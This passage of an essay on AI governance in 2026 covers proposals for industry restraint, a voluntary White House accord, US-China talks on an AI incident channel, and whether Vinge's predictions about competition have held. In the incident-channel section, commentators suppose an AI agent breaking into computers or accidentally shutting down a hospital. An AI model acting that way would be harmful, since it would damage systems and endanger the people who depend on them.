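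In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed shared restraint: outside evaluators inside AI companies, a coordinated pace of progress across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman promised to match that commitment, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

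Evaluators do not slow anybody down by themselves, though they could tell each company whether the others were cutting corners. The second proposal would slow development, but it needs nearly every leading company to take part, and competition law may stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. The release was not necessarily hypocritical, because in the two-country game, a player who sincerely prefers joint restraint will still race until the other side agrees to stop.

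On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Donald Trump, who also signed it, promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. The auditors might one day help verify a slowdown, but the accord is hardly evidence that a slowdown is possible.

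### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed a few days earlier to hold talks on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the talks would take place by November. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also promise a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, while Beijing called them an AI dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording.

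The channel will need a lot of work before anyone can use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

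On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the work had begun. He said the two countries also expected to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He did not mention any limit on what either country may build.

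A warning channel could still help. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests less than two months later. Talks about accidents could also bring American and Chinese estimates of the danger closer together, and the two-country game suggests that trust helps only once that happens. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He thought America was ahead, but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. Neither has much reason to accept a limit while both think they can win.

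Vinge's claim about laws is still untested, because neither country has passed one that limits how capable an AI may be. His broader prediction, that competition would keep the work going even when people were afraid of it, has held up well so far. But the pauses of 2026 show that a bad enough accident can make even a leading company stop for a while, which Vinge did not allow for.
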